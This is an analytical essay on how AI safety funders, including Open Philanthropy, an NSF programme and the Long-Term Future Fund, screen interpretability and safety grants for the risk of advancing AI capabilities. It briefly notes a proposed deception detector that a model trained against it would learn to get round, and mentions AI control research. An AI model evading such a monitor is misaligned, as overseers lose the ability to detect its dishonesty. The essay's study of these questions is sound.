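
Research on "externalizing reasoning" aims to make models do more of their thinking in text. A language model can work through a problem in writing before it answers, which lets people check its reasoning, but it can also do some of the thinking in its activations, where people can't easily see it. Open Philanthropy wanted to train models that are very weak when they answer immediately and much stronger when they reason at length. Companies were already building models that reason in text, so proposals had to go "beyond the commercial frontier" by widening this performance gap more than existing methods do.

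This condition would exclude some capabilities work, especially projects that repeat what companies are doing anyway, but it doesn't separate safe gains from risky ones. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly when it responds immediately and 70% when it reasons in text first. One project could widen this difference from 30 points to 50 by lowering the first figure to 20%, and another could do so by raising the second to 90%. Only the second project improves the model's best performance. A spillover rule would have to account for the higher figure as well as the difference.

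Other parts of the guide contain similar limits. For research on inputs that make models misbehave, Open Philanthropy wanted cases where a model competently pursues a harmful goal. It excluded ordinary mistakes and hallucinations, which it expected to become less common as companies made their models more capable. A project like Goodfire's would probably not have qualified in that area. Here too, the funder was avoiding work that would happen without its money, and did not describe it as dangerous.

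Open Philanthropy wanted its research area on model "psychology", which studies models' motives through their behaviour, to stay focused on motives and decisions. It therefore did not plan to fund research there on how models learn new skills, understand language or interpret images. Of its limits, this one looks most like a ban on capabilities research, but elsewhere in the same guide Open Philanthropy invited applicants to study how models learn from context.

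Excluding work that companies already do can reduce wasted money and slightly reduce spillover into capabilities. If a company would have made a discovery next month anyway, a grant for the same discovery speeds up capabilities by at most a month. The risk is larger with work that companies are not doing, which is also where a safety grant can contribute most. A funder that uses this exclusion therefore still has to check its most attractive proposals for capabilities risk.

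### Why transparent architectures faced a high bar

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for setting a high bar for proposals on new architectures. It thought researchers had found the topic more appealing than their chances of success justified, and it worried that its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. Neither reason concerned the risk of advancing AI capabilities, though new architectures are an obvious source of that risk.

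Open Philanthropy gave almost the same reasons for its high bar on conceptual research about AI risk, where grantees would mostly write essays. Such essays are very unlikely to help anyone build a stronger model, so concern about advancing capabilities is an implausible explanation for the reasons the two areas share. The third area with a high bar was entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy thought earlier attempts had failed to make clear progress, especially on efficiency. It preferred approaches that might need no more computing power than current methods, whereas a funder worried mainly about capabilities would be wary of efficient new ways to train AI.

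The conditions for architecture proposals also suggest that the funder was not screening for capabilities spillover. Grantees would eventually have to build a model with at least a certain level of ability, and no condition set an upper limit. The funder liked to see an analysis of how much harder it would be to reach frontier capabilities with the new design, but did not require one. If the funder were screening for spillover, this analysis would be the most important part of the proposal, because a design that made those capabilities as easy or easier to reach would be a reason to restrict publication or refuse the grant.

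Open Philanthropy welcomed slightly less capable designs and valued simple models that could serve as proxies for more capable ones. It also wrote that interpretable architectures that could compete with transformers would be great. This is close to Olah's position in 2021.

Open Philanthropy had already funded work of this kind. In March 2023, it gave FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, $100,000 for a project led by Alex Tamkin to develop a more interpretable neural network architecture, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* record. Two years later, the guide cited work by Tamkin and colleagues as an example of research in the area. The high bar probably reduces spillover because fewer architecture projects get money. But it would no longer do so if Open Philanthropy hired an architecture expert who thought the work was promising, since both of its stated reasons for the high bar would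 then be weaker.

### Can a safety case do the work of a screen?

A funder might argue that it doesn't need a separate test for capabilities spillover. An applicant whose main product would be a stronger model has little to write about reducing risk, and a critical reader should notice. This probably catches a lot of ordinary machine learning research that applicants present as safety work. It also takes very little extra effort, because the funder has to judge the safety case anyway.

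It works less well on projects with both real benefits and risks. Suppose reviewers score each proposal's safety benefit out of 10 and fund everything that scores at least 6. They don't score the harm from faster capabilities, which the last two columns show on the same scale.

| Proposal | Safety benefit | Harm from spillover | Benefit minus harm | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception | 7 | 1 | 6 | Yes |
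| Learning from context | 7 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Auditing small models | 5 | 0 | 5 | No |

The reviewers treat the first two proposals as equally good, although the first is worth three times as much after subtracting the harm. They also reject the third, which is worth more than the second. The numbers are invented, but reviewers can make this mistake whenever they score only benefits.

A high standard for safety benefits would still reduce spillover if the most beneficial projects tended to be the least risky. This may be true of monitoring, where a good lie detector helps safety more than it helps a model's abilities. The opposite is probably true of discoveries about how models learn, because the more important a mechanism is, the more its explanation helps both auditors and designers. Raising the standard for this research could therefore increase the spillover per grant.

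A theory proposal could also qualify even if its link to safety was quite indirect, as long as the theory could apply to real language models. In the theory section of its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy welcomed attempts to explain why neural networks perform so much better than mathematical guarantees predict. It conceded that such questions were not directly related to the risks of powerful AI, but hoped the answers would lead to better theories of what models learn.

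Open Philanthropy may also have been unsure whether faster progress was bad. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Luke Muehlhauser, the funder's AI governance director, raised the question in 2020. He thought faster AI development might improve politics by increasing economic growth, but might also leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Berger and Oehlsen consider it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI, and describe grants for using AI to develop vaccines.

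The 2025 call contains a similar tension. Open Philanthropy noted that fundamental research can take decades to become useful, but it might still help in time if AI takes many years to become dangerously capable or if society chooses to slow AI development. In that case, spillover reduces the value of the funder's other grants by leaving them less time to produce results. But the call also describes a future in which progress is fast and capable AI assistants do much of the safety research. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, later wrote that better models had already made experimental safety research more tractable.

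A grantmaker who thinks extra capabilities would be harmful in some futures and helpful in others has reason to judge spillover case by case, but still has to estimate how much a project would add. Open Philanthropy was also familiar with written limits, since it had co-funded a National Science Foundation programme in 2023 that had an exclusion clause.

The published criteria are much better for measuring benefits than for finding harms. They would screen out weak safety proposals, including many that are really capabilities work, but individual grantmakers have to spot strong proposals with dangerous side effects.

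### The interpretability grants

The 2021 call led to grants totalling $16,604,737, according to *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, a page from Good Ventures, the foundation that is Open Philanthropy's largest partner. The page lists 24 recipients, six of them for interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli, Roger Grosse and Yonatan Belinkov. Ganguli later shared the Alignment Project award for work on a more predictable optimiser. The page doesn't give each recipient's project, the amount they received or the reason they were chosen. Open Philanthropy's older version of the page, which has the same title, gives a total of $14,459,002 and a slightly different list of names.

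Individual grant pages give a little more information. The table lists ten interpretability grants, totaling about $4.7 million, that Open Philanthropy made outside that joint announcement. These are only some of its grants in the field.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Northeastern University (David Bau) | $562,128 | Interpreting large language models | Open Philanthropy |
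| March 2023 | FAR.AI (Alex Tamkin) | $100,000 | A more interpretable architecture | Longterm Wiki |
| September 2023 | Northeastern University (Sam Marks) | $116,072 | A postdoctoral position in Bau's laboratory | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2024 | Harvard University (Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas) | $1,000,000 | Interpretability, controllability and safety | Longterm Wiki |
| 2024 | Northeastern University (David Bau) | $1,095,017 | Interpreting large language models | Open Philanthropy |
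| September 2024 | Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group (Atticus Geiger) | $737,000 | Research, course materials and mentoring | Good Ventures |
| April 2025 | Stanford University (Christopher Potts) | $743,500 | AI interpretability | Longterm Wiki |
| – | Leap Labs | $230,000 | Interpretability methods that work on any type of model | Longterm Wiki |
| – | Neel Nanda | $70,000 | Independent interpretability research | Open Philanthropy |
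| – | FAR AI (with Alex Tamkin) | $50,000 | Machine learning interpretability | Open Philanthropy |

Most of the explanations take a sentence or two to describe the work and say that it falls within the funder's focus on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy wrote that Nanda's research aimed to improve human understanding of neural networks. That understanding would be useful to almost anyone who builds them. None of these explanations discusses spillover, but they also leave out nearly everything else about the decisions, so the omission is very weak evidence about what the grantmakers considered.

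Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs* page gives the most informative reason for a grant. Open Philanthropy made that grant mainly because an external technical adviser recommended it. If the funder relies on an adviser to judge the research, it probably also relies on that adviser to notice how the results might be misused. An adviser asked only about scientific quality and safety benefits may not mention misuse.

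A grant to the research group Timaeus shows how close the two uses can be. Open Philanthropy explained that Timaeus was studying how training data and architecture determine the way models generalize to situations not covered in training, and it hoped for valuable applications in alignment. A developer would want the same knowledge to choose better data and architectures. Open Philanthropy's published reason for the grant covers only alignment, although a grantmaker might have concluded that the safety benefit was much larger than the benefit to capabilities.

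Bau's laboratory received three more grants after the 2021 call, totaling about $1.77 million. A renewal is a good time to check for spillover, because the funder can see how others used the earlier results instead of predicting it. Open Philanthropy noted that each grant followed earlier support, but did not publish an assessment of what that support had achieved.

Geiger's grant also paid for open course materials and a mentoring programme, so some of its effects will depend on where the students go to work. Berger cites MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that the funder has supported since 2019, which reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving counts this as a success, and the figure suggests that most of the training money is not producing capabilities researchers. To estimate spillover, the funder would also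 need to know what the other alumni do and how often people in safety jobs at AI companies help improve products.

### Coefficient Giving since the 2025 call

In his annual letter for 2025, Berger credits the call with helping Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team make more than 200 grants that year, worth $157 million, compared with $46 million the year before. The team had concluded that the field no longer lacked useful lines of research and mainly needed money and people. It changed its approval process for the call to move faster, and other teams were considering similar changes.

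The letter doesn't break down the grants by research area or describe the proposals the team rejected. It therefore doesn't show how much of the money went to interpretability, or whether the team rejected or changed any project because of spillover.

Several people at Open Philanthropy have written that it has too few grantmakers. Favaloro, who worked on its technical safety grants, said that a staff shortage had limited its giving, although staff had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. The 2026 post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance but depend on very few advisers to find and check projects. A short-staffed team has a good reason to avoid long reviews. It also has a reason to write down the questions it considers important, since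 new grantmakers lack years of experience.

The current team has people who could judge spillover from interpretability. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page lists two programme officers with a background in the field: Jake Mendel, formerly a research scientist at Apollo Research, and Max Nadeau, who studied interpretability and the robustness of machine learning. MATS fellows who join the team may investigate grants and draft parts of future calls, after reviewing the literature and consulting outside experts. They could ask those experts about spillover before the funder chooses its research areas and criteria.

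Coefficient Giving's 2026 calls have covered other subjects. One, on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, closed in February. Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving invites founders to start ambitious safety organisations, and compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have institutions that investigate failures or check for them in advance.

Coefficient Giving is also making much larger grants. In 2026, it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Leaders of organisations that receive grants this large will choose many of their projects after the money arrives, so a grantmaker can't check each project for spillover beforehand. The grantmaker can instead ask how the organisation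 decides what to study and publish, and who has the authority to hold back a result.

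## The National Science Foundation programme of 2023 and its exclusion clause

Open Philanthropy helped to pay for a US government programme that had a rule against making AI safer simply by making it perform better. Open Philanthropy's own calls had no such rule. The National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million in two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. A learning-enabled system is one that uses machine learning, such as a self-driving car, hospital software or a large general model that other products build on.

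NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, of up to $800,000 for smaller projects and $1.5 million for larger ones. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million for NSF to regrant. The programme's $20 million total was a lot of money for the field at the time. A commenter on *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, the post announcing the programme on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, compared the total with an estimate that the world had spent $10 million to $50 million on AI safety in 2020.

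NSF managed the review and decided on individual awards, while the private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, could only observe. They had access to the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. Government officials were therefore responsible for applying the written exclusion, although Open Philanthropy helped fund the programme. It is unclear which side wanted the exclusion, because the announcement mentions a year of negotiation but not who asked for what.

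### What NSF ruled out

NSF excluded proposals to apply existing machine learning methods without considering matters such as robustness and rare disasters, to study learning-enabled systems without also studying their safety, or to secure systems against attackers. It also excluded projects whose safety benefits would come "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety", and gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a metric.

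Two teams might propose ways to keep a delivery robot from knocking people over. One plans to make its camera software better at recognising objects of every kind, and expects this to reduce collisions. The other plans a monitor that stops the robot whenever the camera shows something unlike the training data. The clause probably excludes the first project, because it can make the robot safer only by making it more accurate. The monitor would prevent collisions even if the camera software never improved, so NSF could fund it.

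Reviewers can easily apply this clause because applicants have to explain in their proposals how their work would make a system safer. Nobody has to predict who else might use the results.

The clause is hardest to apply when the same metric measures both safety and ordinary performance. At a later meeting of the programme's researchers, participants noted that safety in generative AI could mean an absence of hallucinations (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). By that definition, a project like Goodfire's, which used probes to reduce false claims, would improve safety directly. But a reviewer who saw factual accuracy as a standard performance metric could exclude it. The call doesn't explain how to tell whether a metric is "unrelated to safety", though applicants may have had more guidance from a public webinar NSF held in April 2023 to answer questions.

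### Does the clause exclude capability spillover?

The announcement said that research with "high capabilities externalities" was explicitly out of scope, and quoted the clause as proof. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the clause excludes only work that makes a system safer by improving its performance on standard measures. The commenter thought it might still allow research that improves a model's situational awareness (its knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it), or that produces insights into how models work that are more useful for capabilities than for safety.

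The commenter's reading fits the text better. "Primarily" suggests that a reviewer should exclude a project if more of its safety benefit comes from better ordinary performance than from direct safety improvements. This comparison leaves out how much the project would help developers build stronger models. An applicant could therefore bring a project into scope by adding enough direct safety benefit, for example with a good monitor, without reducing the help it gives those developers.

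Some researchers present a faster training method as safety research, arguing that better models make fewer mistakes. Such projects could advance capabilities considerably, and the clause would rightly exclude most of them.

But NSF probably had a different reason for the clause. In the call, it argued that safety requires more than improving accuracy, efficiency and scalability, and it did not describe faster AI progress as a danger. The workshop report similarly argues that safety suits government-funded academic research because companies find it hard to make money from and so give it a lower priority. On this view, the clause stops safety money from paying for improvements that industry would fund anyway. Open Philanthropy later made a similar argument when it asked for work on readable reasoning "beyond the commercial frontier". The workshop took place two years after the call, though,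 so its report is only indirect evidence of what NSF intended.

### Two invented proposals

Suppose a radiology group asks for $700,000 to improve software for finding tumours in chest X-rays. The group will collect more scans and retrain the network, hoping to raise its accuracy on a standard test from 90% to 94%. Patients would be safer because the software would make fewer mistakes. This benefit would come entirely from higher accuracy on a standard task, which is NSF's own example. A reviewer would therefore probably exclude the proposal, even though the work would hardly help anyone build a more capable general model.

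A second group asks for the same amount to study language models that summarise medical records. These models sometimes leave out an allergy that a doctor recorded forty pages earlier. The group will find the attention heads that retrieve details from far back in the text, then build a monitor that reads their activations and warns the doctor when the model has missed an allergy. The group aims to catch 95% of these omissions in English records of up to 100 pages, and will test the monitor on a hospital's real system.

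This proposal passes because doctors would get the warnings even if the summaries never improved, and because the group has stated a precise goal and the conditions under which it should hold. But the group would also publish an explanation of how models retrieve information from long texts. People who design new architectures would want to read it, just as the Stanford group wanted to know what induction heads do. The clause therefore admits this project even though it has more spillover than the excluded one, which has almost none.

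Reviewers could still have objected to the second proposal, but they would have had to go beyond the clause and consider what people who didn't care about the monitor might do with the findings.

### Interpretability and "improving the performance"

NSF's description of the research it wanted makes the announcement's reading harder to defend. NSF wrote that safety may sometimes depend on new ways of "interpreting the internal logic of learned models" to find unexpected behaviour that black-box testing would miss. In the same sentence, it added methods for "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". The announcement quoted only the first part, to show that transparency research was welcome.

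NSF may have used "performance" to mean safe performance. Researchers who find a dangerous mechanism inside a model will want to repair it, and NSF could hardly have invited them to look for faults without letting them fix any. But the wording also covers changes that make a model better at ordinary tasks, such as those made by Sharma and colleagues' method, which raised accuracy by deleting parts of a model's weights.

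A proposal to develop that method could therefore match NSF's invitation and still fall under the exclusion if the applicants expected safety to come only from higher accuracy. They would have had a better chance if they had proposed to remove one dangerous behaviour, even if the technique and its effect on the model's other abilities were the same.

### How NSF scored proposals

NSF judged proposals by the two criteria it uses for all its grants, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and added four for this programme. Applicants had to:

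- describe the learning components and explain why they suited the system;
- state in plain language what safety meant for the whole system, and why it was critical;
- list the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe, with a technique for checking how far it was safe;
- show how they would validate the technique through simulation, prototypes and tests on actual systems.

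Each of these needed its own labelled section in the proposal, and NSF returned proposals missing any of these sections without reviewing them. NSF did not require a section on the exclusion clause, and none of the six criteria concerns harm from more capable AI.

The broader impacts criterion may even have favoured spillover. NSF's examples of valuable outcomes include more partnerships between universities and industry and greater economic competitiveness for the United States. A reviewer could reasonably have given the medical records project extra credit because AI companies would use its findings. NSF also wanted general methods that apply to state-of-the-art systems, and wanted attention paid to whether they scale. These requirements, like Olah's similar ones for Open Philanthropy in 2021, probably increase spillover.

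The four extra criteria probably had more effect than the clause on how much interpretability research NSF funded. A control engineer can promise that a drone will stay inside a set region as long as the wind stays below a given speed. A researcher studying how a network works internally usually can't promise anything so definite about the whole system, and may not know at the start which behaviour the findings will concern.

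### The awards

NSF announced the first awards in October 2023. It gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more money and slightly more projects than it had planned. NSF published a short summary of each project and described none of them as interpretability research.

Most of the projects concern machines that act in the physical world. Princeton researchers planned to monitor robots such as self-driving cars and intervene when necessary, and a team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked mainly on power systems. A few projects were closer to the language models that worry AI safety funders. A Harvard project sought mathematical assurances that generative AI would behave as intended, and researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms to check and enforce safety limits on systems that generate sequences. The project summaries could omit an interpretability method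 that a team uses, but interpretability was not the main subject of the round.

These projects probably carry little risk of advancing frontier models, mostly because of their subjects. A better supervisor for a home robot, for example, is not much use for training a chatbot. One possible exception is the work of a team led from Michigan, which planned safe methods based on distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the range of rewards an action might bring instead of only the average. Developers might use such methods for purposes unrelated to safety, such as making systems learn better from rewards.

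NSF made further awards after the January 2024 deadline, but it does not seem to have announced a total and summaries for them as it did for the first round. One award, apparently from the second round, is *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, which is listed on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems. The project is about combining systems that plan with a model of their surroundings and systems that learn directly from experience. This is again a control problem, not an attempt to interpret a trained network.

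The February 2025 workshop gives a better picture of the whole programme because it brought together researchers from both rounds. Most of the investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified. The organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing to broaden the discussion. The open questions in the workshop report include what role interpretability could play in defending language models against attacks, although NSF had excluded research on securing systems against adversaries from the original call.

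### Whether anyone applied the clause

There seems to be no public record of NSF rejecting a proposal under the clause. That is weak evidence about how often reviewers used it, because NSF keeps reviews confidential. Rejected applicants receive their reviews and an explanation, which they could publish, but few researchers want to advertise a rejection. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could also read the reviews, so they were in a good position to learn whether the clause worked, and what kinds of proposal it excluded, before Open Philanthropy wrote its much larger call for proposals in 2025.

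One award gives a small clue to how NSF applied its scope limits. NSF had excluded work on security against adversaries, but it funded a University of Virginia project with "adversarial" in its title. The researchers planned to create rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, and then improve the software. The project involves no attacker, so it does not break the rule. Reviewers apparently judged it by its purpose rather than its vocabulary. If they read the "downstream effect" clause the same way, they would have looked at how a project was supposed to make a system safer, and would not have disqualified it for a side benefit to capabilities.

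Comments from Michael Littman, an NSF official, also suggest that the agency did not see better performance as a problem. The trade site Potomac Officers Club reports that he hoped for an algorithm that would "learn to be better, rather than degrade" as it received more data. This is a sensible aim for a safety programme, because a robot that gets worse as it learns is dangerous, but AI companies want the same thing.

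### After the second round

The programme ended after its two planned rounds. NSF has archived the programme's page, which lists no successor. The grants continued after the call closed because teams had up to four years to finish their work. NSF shares the teams' annual and final reports with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Those reports could show whether any project improved ordinary performance more than its proposal suggested.

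NSF has since returned to interpretability with a different partner, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In June 2026, the two agencies announced a university research forum covering interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control (ways of using AI systems safely even if they might misbehave), all for national security applications, with projects of $750,000 to $3 million (Griffin, 2026, *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*).

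## The Long-Term Future Fund: judgement by individual grantmakers

The Long-Term Future Fund doesn't seem to have published a rule about capability spillover before it began to close. But its managers discussed the problem in public, more candidly than staff at Open Philanthropy or NSF did. Their fullest discussion came in 2023, after a would-be donor withheld $300,000 to $400,000 for fear that money for AI safety was advancing AI capabilities. Several managers partly shared that fear, and each dealt with it differently when judging grants.

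### How the managers decided

The fund accepted applications all year, many of them from individuals who wanted a stipend for a few months of research or study. One manager investigated each application, and others could then score it. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report (2021), four of the six managers gave the highest possible score to one grant that spring. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager, did not vote on funding for a researcher he was working with.

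Applications soon grew faster than the staff. Linch Zhang, a fund manager, invited questions from the public in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. One manager answered that, for the vast majority of grants, one person did the evaluation and the chair then checked the decision. Others said that two or three people usually rated each grant, with more for large or borderline ones. The managers had been too busy for months to discuss grants much with each other.

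The fund then had the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time grantmakers and received roughly 90 applications a month. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, they had about two and a half hours for each application, including emails and references. A careful look at spillover would have taken much of that time. One manager guessed that they wrote out an explicit estimate of costs and benefits for only 5% to 20% of grants.

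When managers disagreed about a project, they put it to a vote. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, write that the fund usually leaned towards a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral. They thought one person's enthusiasm was a better sign of a rare big success than mild approval from everybody. This makes sense if the worst outcome is a wasted grant, but less sense for spillover, because a manager who has never thought about a project's side effects will also look neutral.

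The fund also published eligibility criteria in 2023, which cover an applicant's career stage, skills and likely impact but don't mention harm from more capable AI. Managers could reject a project on that ground, but no form or scoring rule listed it as something to consider.

### The donor's objection

The donor wrote on the forum LessWrong that AI safety might be "a front for funding advancement of AI capabilities", and thought this was at least partly true. The donor also pointed out that several people connected with the fund had ties to Anthropic, which the donor considered dangerous. The money would have paid for about three weeks of grants at the rate the fund spent over the following winter.

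Zhang replied in a personal capacity and did not try to persuade the donor to give. Zhang could not promise that giving to the fund would do more good than harm, and doubted that any work aimed at the far future had much more than a 60% or 70% chance of being positive overall. The most obvious way for the fund to do harm was by advancing capabilities more than safety.

Zhang described the managers as "pretty conscious about downside risks in capabilities enhancements", but expected them to disagree about how much weight to give those risks and which projects were riskiest. Zhang guessed that they handled the problem better than most or all other large funders with similar aims. A donor with good judgement and contacts who cared only about not advancing capabilities could probably do better, since the fund also had other goals.

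Zhang's own role was less reassuring. Zhang evaluated few alignment grants, leaving them to managers with more technical knowledge, and tried to flag possible harms in the rest of the fund's work. Those flags were more often about an applicant's integrity or treatment of other people, and possibly none had concerned capabilities. Zhang also admitted that the fund had not kept good track of grants that turned out badly, and could not have listed its ten worst. The managers were working on this.

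Without such a list, a manager who believes that spillover is rare can't check that belief against the outcomes of earlier grants. The fund's managers would have had much the same impression whether it had made no harmful interpretability grants or several.

### Many small bets

Zhang suggested thinking of a grantmaker's work as a long series of slightly favourable coin flips. Suppose the fund makes 100 grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. The expected total is 20 units of good. If the results are independent, the portfolio has about a 97% chance of doing more good than harm, compared with 60% for any single grant.

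Zhang gave several reasons why real grants are less safe than this. A few results may be far larger than the rest, and one grant that did 50 units of harm would outweigh the expected benefit of all 100. The results may also depend on a shared assumption, and if all the fund's grants succeed or fail together, the chance of a good outcome falls back to 60%, however many it makes.

Shared assumptions are a particular problem for interpretability. Almost every grant in the field depends on the assumption that understanding models helps the people who check them more than the people who build them. If that is wrong, spreading money over twenty interpretability projects does little to reduce a fund's risk.

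Another participant listed many ways a promising safety grant could backfire, including some that involve no technical spillover. For example, an AI company might respond to a better safety technique by building a more capable model than it would otherwise have dared to. The participant still favoured funding safety research, because without it capabilities would almost certainly outpace safety. The participant thought such research might bring a dangerous system somewhat sooner, but could not see how it would predictably make one more likely in the end.

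### Deliberate and accidental advances

The most detailed defence of the fund came from Lawrence Chan, a part-time guest manager who worked at ARC Evals, a group developing safety standards for AI companies. Chan thought he probably had the closest ties to Anthropic and OpenAI of any current manager, and had recently evaluated more AI safety grants than anyone else at the fund. He sympathised with the donor. Before joining ARC Evals, he had worried mainly that its work might advance capabilities or make AI companies look safer than they were.

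Chan argued that people in the AI safety community had advanced capabilities, but that in the overwhelming majority of cases they had been trying to. OpenAI, for example, built GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on purpose and not as a side effect of alignment research. The one exception Chan saw was some applied work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers had developed RLHF partly for safety, and it helped turn language models into products that people would pay for.

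Zhang gave similar examples. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were worried about AI safety when they decided to found DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, introduced them to Peter Thiel, their first funder. No reviewer of safety research could have prevented that. Zhang considered RLHF the strongest example from technical safety work.

Chan's second argument was that research aimed at a goal is probably about ten times as effective at advancing it as research that helps incidentally. A safety project would then advance safety much more than capabilities, and would advance capabilities much less than deliberate capabilities research does. Chan did not know the exact multiplier, and a funder would still have to decide how to weigh a unit of progress on safety against one on capabilities.

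Both arguments are weaker for interpretability than for safety research in general. Chan counted advances that people working on AI safety had made themselves. The H3 architecture would not count, because a Stanford group with no evident connection to the safety community designed it using findings from Anthropic. Spillover often happens when outsiders use a published result, and a list of what the safety community built will miss most of those cases.

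Chan also limited the tenfold guess to research that is not foundational. The guess therefore applies fairly well to a project to build a lie detector, but not to a study of how transformers learn from context, since discoveries about basic mechanisms can be useful to people with very different goals. This makes it a better reason to fund probes than reverse engineering.

But RLHF shows why a low average effect on capabilities is only partly reassuring. If nine safety projects in ten have no effect on capabilities and the tenth creates a new industry, the tenth matters more than all the others. Chan was unsure how much the safety community had contributed to RLHF's commercial success, and nobody else in the discussion tried to measure that contribution.

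Oliver Habryka, another manager, was much closer to the donor's view. He was "very worried" and could offer little reassurance, except that he thought about the problem a lot and tried to counteract it in his own evaluations. By then he handled only a small minority of the fund's grants. Habryka thought it unlikely that AI safety was a front for capabilities work, and more plausible that AI companies and people in the effective altruism network had captured the field and were using it mainly to build their own influence.

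Zhang and colleagues later summed up the discussion for donors by saying the fund could not offer strong assurances. Zhang added that the managers who had replied were probably more negative and uncertain than the typical manager. The exchange is still good evidence that some managers considered spillover, which the fund's eligibility criteria do not show. It is weaker evidence about how often this changed a decision, since none of them mentioned refusing a grant because of it.

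### Whether training grants supply AI companies

The donor's worry about Anthropic raised the separate question of what grantees would do with their skills. The fund often paid people to learn machine learning so they could work on safety. Some might build more capable models instead, but others might have gone straight to an AI company if the fund had turned them down.

Chan believed that a shortage of grants was probably leading more people to join Anthropic. He knew of people interviewing for its capabilities teams because they wanted a reasonably secure job connected with safety and could find nothing else. He suspected that a good fraction of the people he wanted to fund but couldn't would be less likely to join such a company if they received a grant. Chan himself had turned down an offer from Anthropic the previous December.

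Another manager agreed, but thought this held only while the fund was so short of money. At the time, it was choosing among strong applicants who could often get a job at an AI company but preferred not to. If it had more money, it would return to making training grants to talented people who were not yet good enough for such a job. This manager thought those grants were cost-effective but expected more spillover from them, because some recipients would become employable at an AI company only through the grant.

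Both effects are plausible. To use invented figures, suppose 30% of a group of applicants would take a capabilities job without a grant and 10% would do so with one. A hundred grants would then keep 20 people out of such jobs. For beginners, the figures might be 5% without a grant and 15% with one, so a hundred grants would put 10 more people in them. The fund had no real figures. It had made large numbers of training grants for only a few years, and managers were still planning an outside evaluation when they announced their 2023 results.

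The fund had used the same reasoning to support a grant as early as 2019, when it gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study AI safety and current techniques before starting a doctorate. The manager who wrote up the grant feared that a conventional academic path could push people straight into capabilities research, which he generally thought was harmful even when the researchers cared about safety. He thought that time to consider the wider effects of their work might prevent this.

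Managers also disagreed about whether the fund should pay people to slow AI down. During Zhang's question session, someone worried about spillover asked them to support campaigns for a global moratorium. One new manager wanted to fund work that bought time for alignment research, but saw few applications. Another was unsure such work would help, partly because of what researchers call an overhang. If developers stop training large models while chips keep getting better and more plentiful, capabilities may jump when training resumes. A manager who takes this risk seriously may also be less alarmed by a small amount of spillover today.

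### Interpretability grants

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants over 16 months, totalling about $12 million. Most have only a one-line description, but fund managers explained some at length. The table gives four interpretability grants from that period and two from the next report.

| Recipient | Amount | Project | Main reasons for the grant | Spillover discussed? |
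|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner | $220,000 | Interpreting models trained by reinforcement learning, and a theory of how they form values | Turner's earlier work was better than the manager had expected | No |
| Leap Laboratories | $195,000 | Starting an interpretability company or institute | Methods for any type of model; findings that others can check | No |
| Kaarel Hänni and three colleagues | $167,480 | Detecting dishonesty from a model's activations | Strong references; possibly better monitoring | No |
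| Joseph Bloom | $50,000 | Reverse engineering a model that chooses actions | Neglected subject; solid first results | No |
| Logan Smith | $40,000 every six months | Tools for alignment research, later sparse autoencoders | Very interpretable results | No |
| Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid | $40,000 | Turning research on steering into academic papers | High quality; closer contact with academic researchers | Yes |

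In his writeup for Hänni's group, Thomas Larsen assessed the grant carefully but did not mention spillover, the risk that the project could also speed up AI. He asked whether the project would help alignment if it succeeded, and how likely the team was to succeed. He doubted that it could lead to a full solution, because a model that developers trained against the detector would learn to get round it. But he thought that evidence of deception might persuade people to stop increasing capabilities in time.

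The steering grant is the only one of the six whose writeup discusses capability spillover. Thiergart and MacDiarmid had already described their main findings on steering language models and on the inner workings of a maze-solving network in LessWrong posts. The fund paid for outside writers to help turn the posts into academic papers.

Zhang and colleagues expected academic criticism to make the research more rigorous. They also hoped the papers would attract mainstream machine learning researchers to alignment, and that the arrangement would save senior alignment researchers the time of writing for journals. But better steering might make AI more profitable and so speed up development of more capable systems. Zhang wrote that the managers had often found it hard to decide whether to fund useful alignment work with this kind of side effect, and were still learning how to get it right. Zhang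 guessed that they had been right to make this grant.

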